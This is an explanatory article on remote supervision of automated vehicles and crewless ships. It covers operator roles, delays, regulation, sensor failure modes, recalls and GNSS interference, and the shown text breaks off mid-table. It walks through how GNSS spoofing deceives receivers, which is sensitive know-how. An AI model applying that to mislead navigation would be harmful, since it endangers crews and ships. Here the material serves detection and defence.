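# Operator Attention and Uncertain Information Sources in the Remote Supervision of Automated Vehicles and Ships

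## What remote operators do and what they see

A remote operator supervises, supports or controls a vehicle or ship from somewhere else. Operators work in an operations centre, usually a room of screens, which may be in the same city as the vehicles or on another continent. Companies already run such centres for driverless taxis and automated lorries. Crewless ships are still few, though *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a notice from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, mentions a growing number of trials.

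Remote operators are needed because the automation has limits. Engineers design a driving system for particular roads, speeds and weather, which the industry calls the operational design domain. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes remote operation as a bridging technology, in which a remote operator handles some of the traffic situations that a human driver can manage but current systems cannot.

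A remote operator works from second-hand information. Camera pictures, radar echoes, software labels, charts and what other people say each convey part of the situation, and they sometimes conflict. An operator with several vehicles also has more to watch than one person can cover. The operator therefore has to judge which source to believe and where to look, and both judgements depend on which job the operator is doing.

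### Three jobs

In continuous monitoring, an operator watches one or more vehicles or ships while the automation runs them. Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015), in *From desk to field*, tested one version in a simulated shore control centre for the European research project MUNIN. Each operator monitored six unmanned bulk carriers, with one dashboard per ship and nine information panels per dashboard. A panel stayed green while its values were within preset limits, turned yellow for a condition that needed attention and red for a critical one. The software was supposed to detect trouble first, but if a threshold was wrong or missing, the operator had to notice the problem without an alert. The operator could change a ship's course or speed from the workstation, or ask the supervisor to bring in a captain, who made the final decision under the project's plan.

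Remote assistance is information or advice that an operator gives to an automated vehicle while the vehicle keeps driving itself. Usually, the vehicle's software sends a request when it meets something it cannot classify or a situation it cannot get past. The American robotaxi company Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its agents answer specific requests and do not watch vehicles continuously, and that the driving software can use or reject their answers. An operator can also step in without a request, for example to shut down a vehicle with a defect.

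Remote driving is direct control of steering, braking or propulsion from a distance. The remote driver has to notice hazards and decide how to respond, much as a driver in the seat would. The vehicle may have software that blocks a steering command likely to cause a collision. Some companies combine the jobs. Tesla told a US senator's staff that its operators can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

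| Job | Who has to notice a problem first | Who decides what happens |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | The software, through an alert; the operator where no alert comes | The software, until the operator intervenes |
| Remote assistance | Usually the software, which sends a request | The operator answers; the software acts on the answer or rejects it |
| Remote driving | The operator | The operator, sometimes within automatic safety limits |

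Experts classify remote operation in different ways. Shi and colleagues count only two forms and treat monitoring as part of both, arguing that people monitor well only when they know what they have to detect or react to. By that reasoning, a job description that says only "monitor the fleet" is inadequate. Monitoring still deserves its own row in the table, because it makes a person responsible for noticing what the software has missed.

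Shi and colleagues distinguish remote assistance from remote driving by how the vehicle uses the operator's input. They split the driving software into three stages: sensing the surroundings, planning a movement, and acting through the controls. The operator is assisting if the vehicle uses the input only in the sensing or planning stage, and driving if the input goes straight to the controllers or actuators. Whether an operator is assisting or driving doesn't depend on the workstation's equipment. An operator might turn a steering wheel to show how to get round an object, but if the vehicle treats that movement only as a hint about the object, the operator is assisting.

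Assistance needs special care when the software has detected an object in the lane and the operator replies that the lane is clear to drive. The vehicle may then disregard an object it would otherwise have avoided, and it may enter a situation it wasn't designed for, where its collision avoidance is no longer dependable. In Shi and colleagues' scheme, the operator must therefore go from answering a question to monitoring the vehicle continuously until the manoeuvre is over. The software is allowed to reject bad advice, but this protection is incomplete. In one case, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it a wrong answer.

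### From the scene to the screen

A robotaxi approaches a dark patch on the road, which is a shadow but could be a hole or a piece of rubber. Before an operator can tell which it is, the image of the patch passes through several pieces of equipment, each of which changes it.

The information a remote operator sees starts with cameras and often lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. These sensors record only what is within their range and field of view, and light and weather affect what they capture. No later step can restore what they miss. Sensors can also give false readings, as satellite receivers do under interference.

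Fusion software then combines the readings. It works out the vehicle's own position, groups the sensor returns into objects, classifies each object and predicts where it will go. In the resulting abstract model of the scene, the patch may now be labelled "stationary obstacle". The readings may have fitted a shadow nearly as well, but that uncertainty tends to be lost unless the designers pass a measure of confidence along with the label.

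Designers choose how much of this model to show the operator. Shi and colleagues describe some arrangements in which the operator and the vehicle perceive the scene independently, and others in which the operator sees the objects that the vehicle has detected. The second kind saves time, but it also exposes the operator to the software's mistakes just when the operator needs to correct them. A plain video feed beside the labelled one gives the operator a better chance of noticing these mistakes, although the two feeds are not independent if they come from the same dirty camera.

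Raw sensor data are too bulky to send, so equipment on the vehicle encodes them for the mobile network and software in the operations centre decodes them. Compression saves capacity largely by dropping fine detail, which the operator needs to tell a shadow from a shallow hole. The network adds delay and may lose data. The workstation then stitches camera views together, scales them and lays them out on flat screens, and the operator has to be looking at the right one. The operator's instructions return through a similar chain. If the operator clicks a few points on a map, software joins them into a path, and the path the vehicle receives may differ slightly from the one the operator intended.

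Delay matters most in remote driving. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), Germany's ordinance on remotely driven vehicles, uses the term *Fahrtverzug* for the distance in metres that a vehicle covers without the remote driver's control because of delay in the data link. With a delay of 200 milliseconds in each direction, a car at 50 km/h travels about 5.6 metres after an event on the road before even an instant response reaches it. At 10 miles per hour, the distance is about 1.8 metres.

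For a stationary robotaxi waiting for advice, the same link delay matters little, and the operator's response time matters more. If the operator needs ten seconds to understand the picture and answer, a pedestrian walking at an ordinary pace moves about 14 metres in that time, so the advice can be out of date even with a perfect connection.

Remote ship operators receive information through the same chain, and they also lose the physical cues available on a bridge. An officer on board feels the hull slam, roll and pitch, hears the engines, and knows from experience how a heavy vessel carries on after the rudder is turned. Man and colleagues call the skill of using these cues "ship sense". Ashore, operators must get almost all of this information by sight, from numbers and symbols on several screens. One of the study's participants complained that "here we don't feel the wave, the sound of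 the engines", and asked for onboard cameras with sound to check what the displays showed. Sensors can measure roll and engine vibration, but an operator must remember to look at the roll angle on a dashboard, while an officer on the bridge feels the deck move.

The radio link at sea also varies with the voyage, from good coverage near a port to satellite connections in open water. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), usually called the MASS Code, therefore has ship operators rank their data in advance, so that when capacity falls, the less important items are dropped first and the more important ones still get through. The Code also provides that operators should know the state of the connection. Without that information, they could easily mistake a frozen video image of a calm sea for a live one.

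### Awareness, workload and trust

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term "situation awareness" for perceiving what is there, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The IMO's MASS Code defines it in nearly the same way and includes the condition of the ship's own systems. The three parts can fail separately. An operator may not see a fishing boat on the radar display, may see it but not realize that it is not giving way, or may realize this but misjudge how soon the two vessels will meet.

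Man and colleagues observed several such failures. Four experienced deck officers and one ship's engineer worked through five scenarios in two days, including engine faults, heavy weather and a ship that broke the collision rules. Sometimes no alarm came when one should have. One operator missed an alarm while busy with several tasks. Others received alarms too late to respond comfortably, and one said afterwards, "I didn't have the sense of the urgency". The study tested only five people on a 2015 prototype, so it cannot establish failure rates, and some of the trouble came from faults in that interface. It is more useful as a list of mechanisms that designers should look for.

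Workload is how much of a person's limited mental capacity their current tasks take up. The missed alarm is an example of too much workload. Too little is also harmful, because alertness tends to drop when nothing happens for a long time. Remote operators can experience both in one shift, with hardly anything to do for an hour and then three vehicles in difficulty at once.

Trust calibration is how closely an operator's trust in a source matches the source's actual reliability. An operator who trusts a source too much accepts the label "stationary obstacle" without checking the video. One who trusts it too little rechecks everything, slows down and may start to ignore alerts that need a response. To stay calibrated, trust has to change with conditions, since a camera that is excellent at noon can be nearly useless in fog.

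Operators drift out of the loop gradually, and the drift can begin with reasonable trust. When automation works well for weeks, the operator finds nothing wrong and checks less often, so their understanding of the situation becomes more outdated between checks. Their manual control skills also fade from lack of practice. If the automation then fails, the operator has only a few seconds to both update that understanding and recover those skills. Better automation can make this problem worse because failures become rarer. Man and colleagues found that their participants generally monitored passively, but two days of eventful scenarios are too short to show drift over months of routine service.

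Operators who assist only on request don't have to monitor continuously, but they start each case with no awareness of the situation.

### Staffing and delays in service

Waymo has published the clearest staffing figures. As of 17 February 2026, it had about 70 assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that gave more than 400,000 rides and drove more than four million miles a week. That is one agent for about 43 vehicles, so the agents could not have been watching every car. Even if no agent was ever idle, 70 people working around the clock could have provided at most 11,760 hours of help a week, or less than two minutes per ride.

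The true figure may be far below that ceiling, but outsiders cannot tell. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports on an inquiry to seven American companies, all of which refused to disclose how often their operators intervene. The senator's staff take the refusals as a reason to doubt how autonomous the vehicles are. Waymo replies to such doubts that its agents only advise. Outsiders cannot test either position without knowing the number of requests and the share that a vehicle could not have resolved alone. People planning a centre also need those two numbers far more than the ratio of people to cars.

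The same inquiry collected figures for the delay between vehicle and operator, which Waymo also gives in its own post.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | None given |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | None given |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | None given |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | None given |
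| Zoox | None given | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | None given | None given |

These rows are not strictly comparable. Waymo's figures are medians, so half of its transmissions took longer, and the companies may have measured different parts of the chain. Motional's vehicles typically run with a person on board, so its delays carry less risk. May Mobility's figures are the most instructive because they include a worst case, roughly four times the typical delay, which a designer has to plan for and an average would hide.

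The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no study or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for remote assistance, in which operators advise the vehicle instead of driving it. For remote driving, the office cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds was enough to be dangerous. Several companies told the senator's staff that their vehicles enter a fallback state if they cannot reach an operator in time. This typically means pulling over, which is possible only where there is space.

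### Who must be in charge

Under the MASS Code, a human master, the person who commands the ship, is responsible for it at all times, whatever the degree of automation. The master may be on board or in an operations centre, but must be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment, and a master who takes over in a centre should first have enough time to establish situation awareness. Only one location may control the ship at a time, and both the ship and the centre should clearly show which one has control. A centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates.

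IMO goes further by stating that the responsible operators should always be "able and prepared" to take over from the automation. This is a demanding standard because attention tends to decline during long periods of monitoring. The Code helps somewhat by also calling for watchkeeping duties that maintain attentiveness and "ample time" for operators to build up their picture of the situation, but it leaves the method to the designer.

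The Code covers cargo ships and took effect as a voluntary measure on 1 July 2026. IMO expects to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by the Norwegian ship-classification company DNV, gives 2032 as the earliest date and says that IMO's safety committee accepts that the timetable may have to change.

Road law has no equivalent of a ship's master, and Germany has created two separate roles. One is the technical supervisor, which the German Road Traffic Act has provided for since 2021. This is a natural person who evaluates requests from an automated vehicle and approves a manoeuvre or suggests another. The vehicle must still check the manoeuvre and must not carry it out if it would endanger someone. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. This is remote assistance in Shi and colleagues' terms.

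Germany's remote driving ordinance took effect on 1 December 2025 for five years, as the law firm CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren* explains. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr treats the remote driver as the legal driver for as long as that person controls the vehicle or ought to be controlling it. Remote drivers must be physically in Germany, be at least 21, have held the right class of licence for three years and work for the vehicle's keeper. Their training must cover the causes and effects of delay, faults in video transmission, workload and situation awareness. The location rule would exclude remote driving from the kind of centre abroad that Waymo uses for advice.

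In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers license companies as operators of journeys with no user in charge, meaning that nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving it. The licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey, and the Act leaves most of the detailed duties to regulations. In June 2025 the government brought the first commercial pilots forward to spring 2026 and kept the second half of 2027 as its target for the full system.

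California revised its rules on 28 April 2026. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists licence qualifications, permits and training for remote drivers and remote assistants. State law also requires remote operators to be able to immobilise a vehicle, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, which in effect requires them to keep enough staff on duty even at the quietest hour of the night. Companies must now report each time a driverless vehicle gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a human driver, on the spot or remote, to move it, but the State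 Assembly's list of new reports does not include routine requests for advice.

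## How each information source can fail

An operator who doubts one source has to check it against another, and the check works only if the second source would not be wrong for the same reason. The first task in designing or judging an operations centre is therefore to list what each information source measures, how it fails, what the failure looks like on the operator's screen and which other source could expose it.

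Most failures fall into four kinds. A source is missing when its data do not arrive, and stale when its data describe an earlier moment, as with a frozen video image. It is biased when its readings are wrong in a consistent direction, like a speed sensor that always reads half a knot high. It is falsified when somebody deliberately supplies false data. Operators easily notice missing data when a whole screen goes blank, but they can hardly notice when a sensor fails to detect one object, because the screen then shows empty road or water where the object should be.

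### Sources on a ship

Ships find their position with GNSS, the general name for satellite positioning systems such as GPS. They broadcast their position, identity and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). An electronic chart display (ECDIS) shows the ship on a stored chart.

| Source | What it measures | How it fails | What the operator sees | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
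| GNSS receiver | Position, time, and speed and course over the ground | Missing under jamming; falsified under spoofing | An alarm and no position, or a normal display with a wrong position | Radar distance and direction to a charted landmark |
| AIS | What other ships broadcast about themselves | Missing if a ship carries no AIS or has switched it off; stale between broadcasts; falsified by the sender; wrong if the sender's GNSS is wrong | No symbol where there is a ship, or a ship on dry land | A radar echo in the same place; the camera |
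| Radar | Distance and direction of objects that reflect radio waves | Misses small boats among waves and rain; biased if the compass heading is wrong | Clear water where there is a boat, or a picture rotated by a few degrees | The camera; a second radar on another frequency |
| Camera | Visible light | Loses detail in fog, glare and darkness; stale when the link freezes | A grey image, or a sea that does not move | Radar; a frame counter added by the camera |
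| Echo sounder | Depth of water under the hull | Missing when bubbles pass under the hull; biased by a wrong setting | A blank, or a depth that jumps | Charted depth, corrected for tide, at a position found by radar |
| Chart display | Nothing itself; it combines a stored chart with the GNSS position | Stale if the chart is old; wrong if the position is wrong | A tidy chart with the ship in the wrong place | The radar picture laid over the chart |
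| Speed log | Speed through the water | Biased by marine growth or poor calibration; on some ships, depends on GNSS | A believable speed that is slightly wrong | Engine revolutions compared with the ship's speed table |

Some of these checks are weaker than they look. The echo sounder, for example, can expose a false position only where the depth varies. If the seabed is flat at 40 metres for miles around, a reading of 40 metres fits both the true position and the false one.

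*Going dark*, a July 2026 briefing by the shipping law firm HFW, states that crews should navigate mainly by visual observation and radar and use AIS only as a secondary aid. A remote operator has no window and relies on cameras that share a data link with the other information sources. If the link stalls, the video, radar picture and position become stale together and still agree with one another. The operator's screen therefore needs to show how old each reading is.

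### How jamming and spoofing work

A GNSS satellite transmits a signal that carries the time and the satellite's position. The receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get a distance. Because the receiver's own clock is imprecise, each measured distance includes the same unknown clock error:

measured distance = true distance to the satellite + speed of light × clock error

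A satellite navigation receiver must solve for four unknowns, its three position coordinates and its clock error, so it needs signals from at least four satellites. A timing error of a millionth of a second changes a measured distance by about 300 metres, because the signals travel at the speed of light. They are very faint after travelling about 20,000 kilometres, so a low-power transmitter nearby can overpower them.

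Jamming works as follows:

1. A transmitter sends out radio noise on the frequencies that the satellites use.
2. The receiver can no longer pick out the satellite signals and loses them.
3. With too few satellites left, it stops producing a position and normally raises an alarm.
4. The chart display may switch to dead reckoning, an estimate from the last known position, the heading and the speed.

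Spoofing needs more skill:

1. A transmitter imitates the signals of several satellites at once.
2. The imitations are stronger than the real signals, so the receiver locks on to them.
3. The spoofer shifts the timing of each imitation by a different amount. The receiver measures false distances and calculates a false position.
4. The false signals are strong and consistent with one another, so the receiver may raise no alarm.

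If a spoofer delays every satellite signal equally, the ship's receiver treats the delay as clock error and calculates the correct position but the wrong time.

Arora (2026), writing for the ship insurer UK P&I Club, considers spoofing more dangerous than jamming because crews usually recognise jamming. The UK Hydrographic Office (2025), which publishes navigational charts, says that a complete loss of signal is easy to detect, but warns that weak jamming can distort a position slightly and look much like spoofing. An operator should therefore not assume that a position is accurate because no alarm has sounded.

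A second GNSS receiver on the same ship is a poor check, because the same transmitter can deceive both. Arora recommends receivers that use several satellite systems and frequencies, which are harder to attack. But according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026), many ships receive only the original civilian GPS signal, which anyone can jam or spoof with freely available tools.

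News reports and legal briefings often confuse GPS spoofing with AIS spoofing. HFW uses "AIS spoofing" for a ship whose GPS receiver is picking up false signals. But a ship whose crew know its true position can also deliberately broadcast a false one over AIS, for example to hide a visit to a port under sanctions. The difference matters to an operator who sees an AIS symbol in an impossible place. If false GPS signals are the cause, the operator's own ship may be receiving them too, whereas a deliberate false broadcast affects only that ship's symbol.

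### One false position on several screens

The GNSS receiver supplies the ship's position to much of the other equipment on board. The chart display uses it to place the ship on the chart, the AIS transmitter broadcasts it to other ships and to shore, and the autopilot may steer by it. An operations centre that tracks its fleet on a map takes the position from AIS or from the ship's own data feed, so an error in the receiver's position also appears on the map ashore. One false position therefore makes several screens wrong at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Because the screens all depend on one receiver, their agreement is almost no extra evidence that the position is correct.

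Suppose an uncrewed cargo ship is travelling due east at 12 knots in still water, with its autopilot following a line on the chart. A spoofer makes the ship's GNSS position creep north at one knot. The autopilot compensates by steering about five degrees to the right, which moves the ship south at one knot. After half an hour, the ship is half a nautical mile (about 900 metres) south of the line, but the chart display, the AIS broadcast and the map ashore all show it on the line.

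One clue for the operator is that the compass shows a heading of 095 degrees while the GNSS receiver shows a course over the ground of 090. But an ordinary one-knot current flowing north would produce the same difference, and an operator could easily accept that explanation. Radar will show that the GNSS position is false. If the chart shows a headland four miles due south of the ship, the radar will measure three and a half. With the radar picture laid over the chart, the headland's echo will appear half a mile north of its charted position. Arora counts this overlay among the most effective ways to detect false positions, provided that someone has set it up correctly and is watching it.

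Manufacturers have connected radar to GNSS on many ships, although radar measures distance by timing its own echoes and does not need satellites for this. The Royal Institute of Navigation, a British professional body, published a report on the subject in January 2026, based on a survey of 300 captains and more than 100 experts and on dozens of interviews. According to the institute's announcement, reproduced in RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Maritime* (2026), the equipment connected to GNSS includes radar, radios, speed logs, ships' clocks and satellite communications, and many of these systems do not need satellite data for their main function. The satellite link is a particular concern for a remote operator, who could lose contact with the ship just as its position becomes doubtful.

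The institute's experts are more pessimistic than Arora and the UK Hydrographic Office, who advise crews to fall back on radar, dead reckoning and depth. Ivana-Maria Carionni-Burnett, a captain who chairs the institute's Maritime Navigation Group, argues that traditional techniques cannot overcome interference when manufacturers have "baked in" GNSS receivers to critical systems. Who is right depends on the ship's wiring, which an operations centre can test before the ship enters service. Engineers can imitate jamming by disconnecting the receiver in port and noting which displays fail. To imitate spoofing, they also have to feed a false position into the ship's network and note which displays accept it without an alarm. Any display that follows the false position cannot serve as a check on GNSS.

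A centre with several ships in one region can recognise interference more easily than a single bridge can, because interference often affects many ships at once. An operator who sees three ships jump on the map in the same minute has good reason to suspect the GNSS signals. The operator then cannot use one of those ships' GNSS positions to confirm another's.

### Two ship casualties in 2025

Satellite interference has been linked to two well-known accidents, both involving crewed ships. These accidents provide evidence about navigation equipment and bridge crews, but little direct evidence about remote operation.

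The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near the Eliza Shoals on 10 May 2025 while sailing from Sudan to Jeddah. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reports that two private ship-tracking companies, Pole Star Global and Windward, blamed GPS interference. Steve Bomgardner of Pole Star called it jamming, but he described false signals that the receiver accepted as genuine, which is spoofing. According to HFW, the false data made the ship appear further south than it was, and at one point 80 kilometres inland. The day before the grounding, the British naval reporting centre UKMTO said that ships in the Red Sea were reporting GPS interference lasting several hours.

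The companies worked largely from AIS tracks. These are good evidence that the ship's position data were false, but they do not show what the officers saw on the bridge or which other sources they checked. A position 80 kilometres inland should have been easy to recognise as false. Explaining why the ship still went aground would require a casualty investigation with access to the crew and the bridge recordings.

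The case of the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn is more disputed. Shortly after midnight on 17 June 2025, Front Eagle, carrying about two million barrels of crude oil, turned sharply right and collided with Adalynn off Fujairah in the United Arab Emirates. Both ships caught fire, and the coast guard rescued Adalynn's 24 crew. RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* (2025), which reproduces an article from the trade magazine *Inside GNSS*, reports that Front Eagle's owner, Frontline, and the Joint Maritime Information Center, a naval information service, attributed the collision to "navigational error" and said it was not security related.

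The magazine itself said that interference "unquestionably played a role", though nobody had determined how large. It suggested that a false position could have caused an autopilot to change course, or that unreliable equipment could have added to the crew's workload at night. HFW accepts that Front Eagle had been spoofed several times before the collision, but says the spoofing played no part in it.

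The magazine is more certain than its evidence justifies. Interference in the area that night makes its explanation possible, but does not show that either ship was steering by a false position. The AIS tracks in a widely shared video of the collision show both ships turning towards each other, but those tracks also depend on GNSS, so they are weak evidence of exactly where the ships were. The label "navigational error" does not rule out interference, because an officer who steers by a false position has made a navigational error. On the public evidence, MSC Antonia is a probable case of spoofing, while the cause of the tanker collision remains unresolved.

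HFW warns shipowners that interference would be unlikely to excuse them after a collision. The international collision rules require crews to use all available means to judge the risk and not to rely on scanty information. English courts have repeatedly criticised reliance on AIS.

### Interference in the Gulf

Interference with ships' navigation grew sharply in 2026 when war broke out in the Gulf. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory estimated that about 1,000 ships in the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman had disrupted navigation in March. The laboratory's Todd Humphreys thought that both sides were probably responsible, and that Gulf states might be jamming signals along their own coasts to divert attacking drones. Ships that are not targets can also lose their position, so an operations centre cannot assume that an ordinary cargo voyage is safe from interference.

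Many false positions are obviously wrong. Schuler cites Windward's figures for the first quarter of 2025, when affected ships appeared to jump an average of 6,300 kilometres, up from 600 in the previous quarter. Software can reject a jump of that size automatically, because no ship could have travelled so far in the time. The operator then has no satellite position, as under jamming, but knows it. HFW reports that other false positions are only a few nautical miles from the true one. These are harder to catch with a simple check on the ship's apparent speed, particularly if they drift slowly, as in the example above.

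### Sources on a road vehicle

Automated road vehicles carry several sensors that work on different physical principles, so a remote operator can sometimes use one to check another. The operator also has to judge whether a person is directing traffic or only reacting to it.

| Source | What it measures | How it fails | What the operator sees | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Visible light | Missing detail in smoke, glare, darkness or dirt; blind spots close to the vehicle; stale video | A grey or frozen image, or apparently empty ground | Radar; another camera with a different view |
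| Lidar | Distance to surfaces, from laser pulses | Smoke and spray block pulses or reflect them; dark surfaces return few | A solid-looking cloud, or a gap | Radar; video |
| Radar | Distance and closing speed of objects that reflect radio waves | Little detail; reflections create false objects; software may discard stationary ones | An object with no matching image, or no object | Video and lidar |
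| Map | Stored lanes, signs and speed limits | Stale as soon as roadworks begin | An open lane where there is a closed one | Cones and signs on the video; the road authority's closure notice |
| Software classification | The type and likely movement of an object | Biased towards familiar objects; misses unusual ones | A wrong label, or none | Video without labels |
| Other road users | Their reaction to things the vehicle may not see | Biased, because drivers follow one another into mistakes | Traffic stopping, or continuing, for no visible reason | Signs and signals; a view from another vehicle |
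| Police gestures | An instruction from someone at the scene | Missing when something hides the officer; stale after the instruction changes; falsified by an impostor | A person with a raised arm, or an apparently uncontrolled junction | A call to the police control room |

On roads, smoke can blind cameras and lidar at the same time. Radar penetrates smoke much better, but radar alone gives too little detail to identify a fire hose or a firefighter.

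Recall reports are some of the best public evidence of how these sources fail. Manufacturers write them, so they are companies' accounts of their own failures, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, publishes them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) concerns Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle drove into heavy smoke that hid a fire scene. Nobody had put out cones. The vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote operator, and firefighters placed cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox found no injuries and no similar events. It recalled the software on all 105 affected vehicles and released an update on 15 July.

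NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026) describes the defect as a failure to detect smoke, which let the vehicle enter an area of low visibility. The recall report gives no technical cause, so outsiders cannot tell whether the sensors recorded too little or the software misinterpreted the data. Zoox's account first mentions the remote operator after the vehicle had stopped. This is a general weakness of remote help that the software must request, because a danger it does not recognise will not trigger a request. Cones were also missing, but someone has to put them out, so their absence in the first minutes of an emergency is poor evidence that a road is open.

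Other developers besides Zoox have had similar problems. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, had already told developers to stop their vehicles from interfering with emergency crews, citing "a clear pattern" of such incidents.

An earlier Zoox recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, concerned a blind spot. When moving at less than half a metre per second, the vehicle might not detect a person lying right beside it. An operator looking at the software's display would have seen free space there. A better display would mark the area as unobserved rather than empty.

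A vehicle can detect a hazard correctly and still respond to it wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo vehicles that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slowed down but did not stop. An operator who saw the water correctly labeled could have wrongly assumed that the vehicle would stay out of it.

Waymo's vehicles also drove into closed motorway lanes. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that seven Waymo vehicles drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day, 18 May. Vehicles that run the same software can make the same mistake at the same place, so a second vehicle's classification adds little, though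 its video may help an operator. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the problem returned, with eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo stopped using motorways while it worked on a remedy.

### When a police officer overrides the signal

A traffic light can work properly and still not apply, because a police officer directing traffic at a junction overrides the normal rules. If the light is green but the officer holds up a hand, drivers must obey the officer.

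In November 2026, Waymo filed a recall over this situation, covering 4,488 vehicles according to Rivers. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report, says that a Waymo vehicle followed an officer's directions, its view of the officer was then temporarily blocked, and a collision occurred. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The two accounts suggest that the vehicle moved off when it could no longer see the officer. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November.

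A police officer's instruction to stop remains in force until the officer changes it, even if a lorry passes between the officer and the vehicle. A remote operator who joins while the lorry blocks the view sees a green light and no officer, and could in good faith advise the vehicle to go. Operators should normally prefer newer information, but in this case the older information is still valid. The operator needs the last several seconds of video, or at least an on-screen note that an officer was directing traffic.

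Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, raises two harder cases. The person waving the vehicle through a red light may not be a police officer, or a real officer may direct it towards a road it is not allowed to use. Video alone may not show whether the person is an officer. If the vehicle is in a safe place, the operator can keep it stopped and call the police control room, where staff can confirm whether they have sent anyone to the junction.

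## Choosing between sources that disagree

When an operator keeps a robotaxi stopped and calls the police control room, the operator limits the danger first and finds out the truth afterwards. The same order suits most source disagreements, on the road and at sea:

1. Reduce the danger with an action that is safe whichever source is right.
2. Work out which sources share a cause, and count those as one.
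3. Consult the independent source that best separates the remaining explanations.
4. Decide, by weighing the probability of a fault against the cost of each mistake.
5. Record what the sources showed and what the operator did.

Georgia Tech (2026) reports that mariners can struggle to tell whether a wrong or missing GPS position comes from an equipment fault or interference, and that many ships lack clear procedures. An operations centre has to write its procedure in advance, because each of these steps takes time the operator may not have.

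### Reducing the danger

A ship at 12 knots covers 370 metres a minute, so it reaches a reef 1,500 metres ahead in about four minutes. At six knots it would take eight. Slowing down helps whether or not the satellite position is correct, so the operator does this before investigating why the sources disagree. A large ship loses speed slowly, so the operator has to give the order early.

Acting first can also be dangerous. If a robotaxi brakes hard on a motorway, another vehicle may hit it from behind. A ship that loses too much speed in a strong current steers badly. The UK Hydrographic Office advises crews near the shore to seek more sea room if they can, and accepts that they may have to stop in extreme circumstances. But an operator who has been given a false position may not know which way open water is. Radar can guide a turn away from visible land, but it can't show a submerged reef.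 Planners should therefore choose a safe first action for each stretch of the route before the voyage, so that the operator does not have to compare options in a few seconds.

### Finding the shared cause

ATSB's *Near grounding of Rosco Poplar* (2024), a report by Australia's transport accident investigators, describes a GPS failure on a bulk carrier passing through the Great Barrier Reef early on 4 May 2022. One of the ship's three GPS units began to give false positions, probably because of an antenna fault. A selector switch sent only that unit's output to both chart displays, both radars and the AIS transmitter. The local pilot had brought a portable unit with its own receiver, but had plugged it into the ship's AIS and wrongly believed that its position was independent. The traffic centre ashore was also following the ship by AIS. Seven displays therefore showed the same false position,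 which ended up 1.7 kilometres from the true one.

Ten minutes before the near miss, the second mate checked the ship's position using the distance and direction of a navigation light. But the mate read both from the electronic chart, which measured them from the false position, so the check wrongly showed the ship on its planned track. On the radar picture, another ship's echo had been separated from its AIS symbol for more than half an hour, which was better evidence of the ship's true position. At 3.11 am the pilot noticed that the navigation light was showing red, the colour for unsafe water, and ordered a turn. The ship passed less than 200 metres from a reef that ships normally clear by about 1,500 metres.

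The main objection to this step is that nobody can trace a ship's wiring from memory in an emergency. The solution is to trace it beforehand and label each reading on the screen with the sensor that produced it. Equipment names can mislead. Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, point out that a gyrocompass depends only weakly on satellite signals, while a satellite compass depends on them entirely. Both appear on the display as "heading".

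### Choosing the next check

A useful check gives a different result under each explanation that is still possible. Suppose the ship's radar picture does not fit the chart.

| Explanation | Radar picture laid over the chart | Second GNSS receiver | Other ships nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the ship's own receiver or antenna | Land displaced by the same distance everywhere | Shows a different position | Have no trouble |
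| Spoofing in the area | Land displaced by the same distance everywhere | Usually shows the same false position | Have trouble too |
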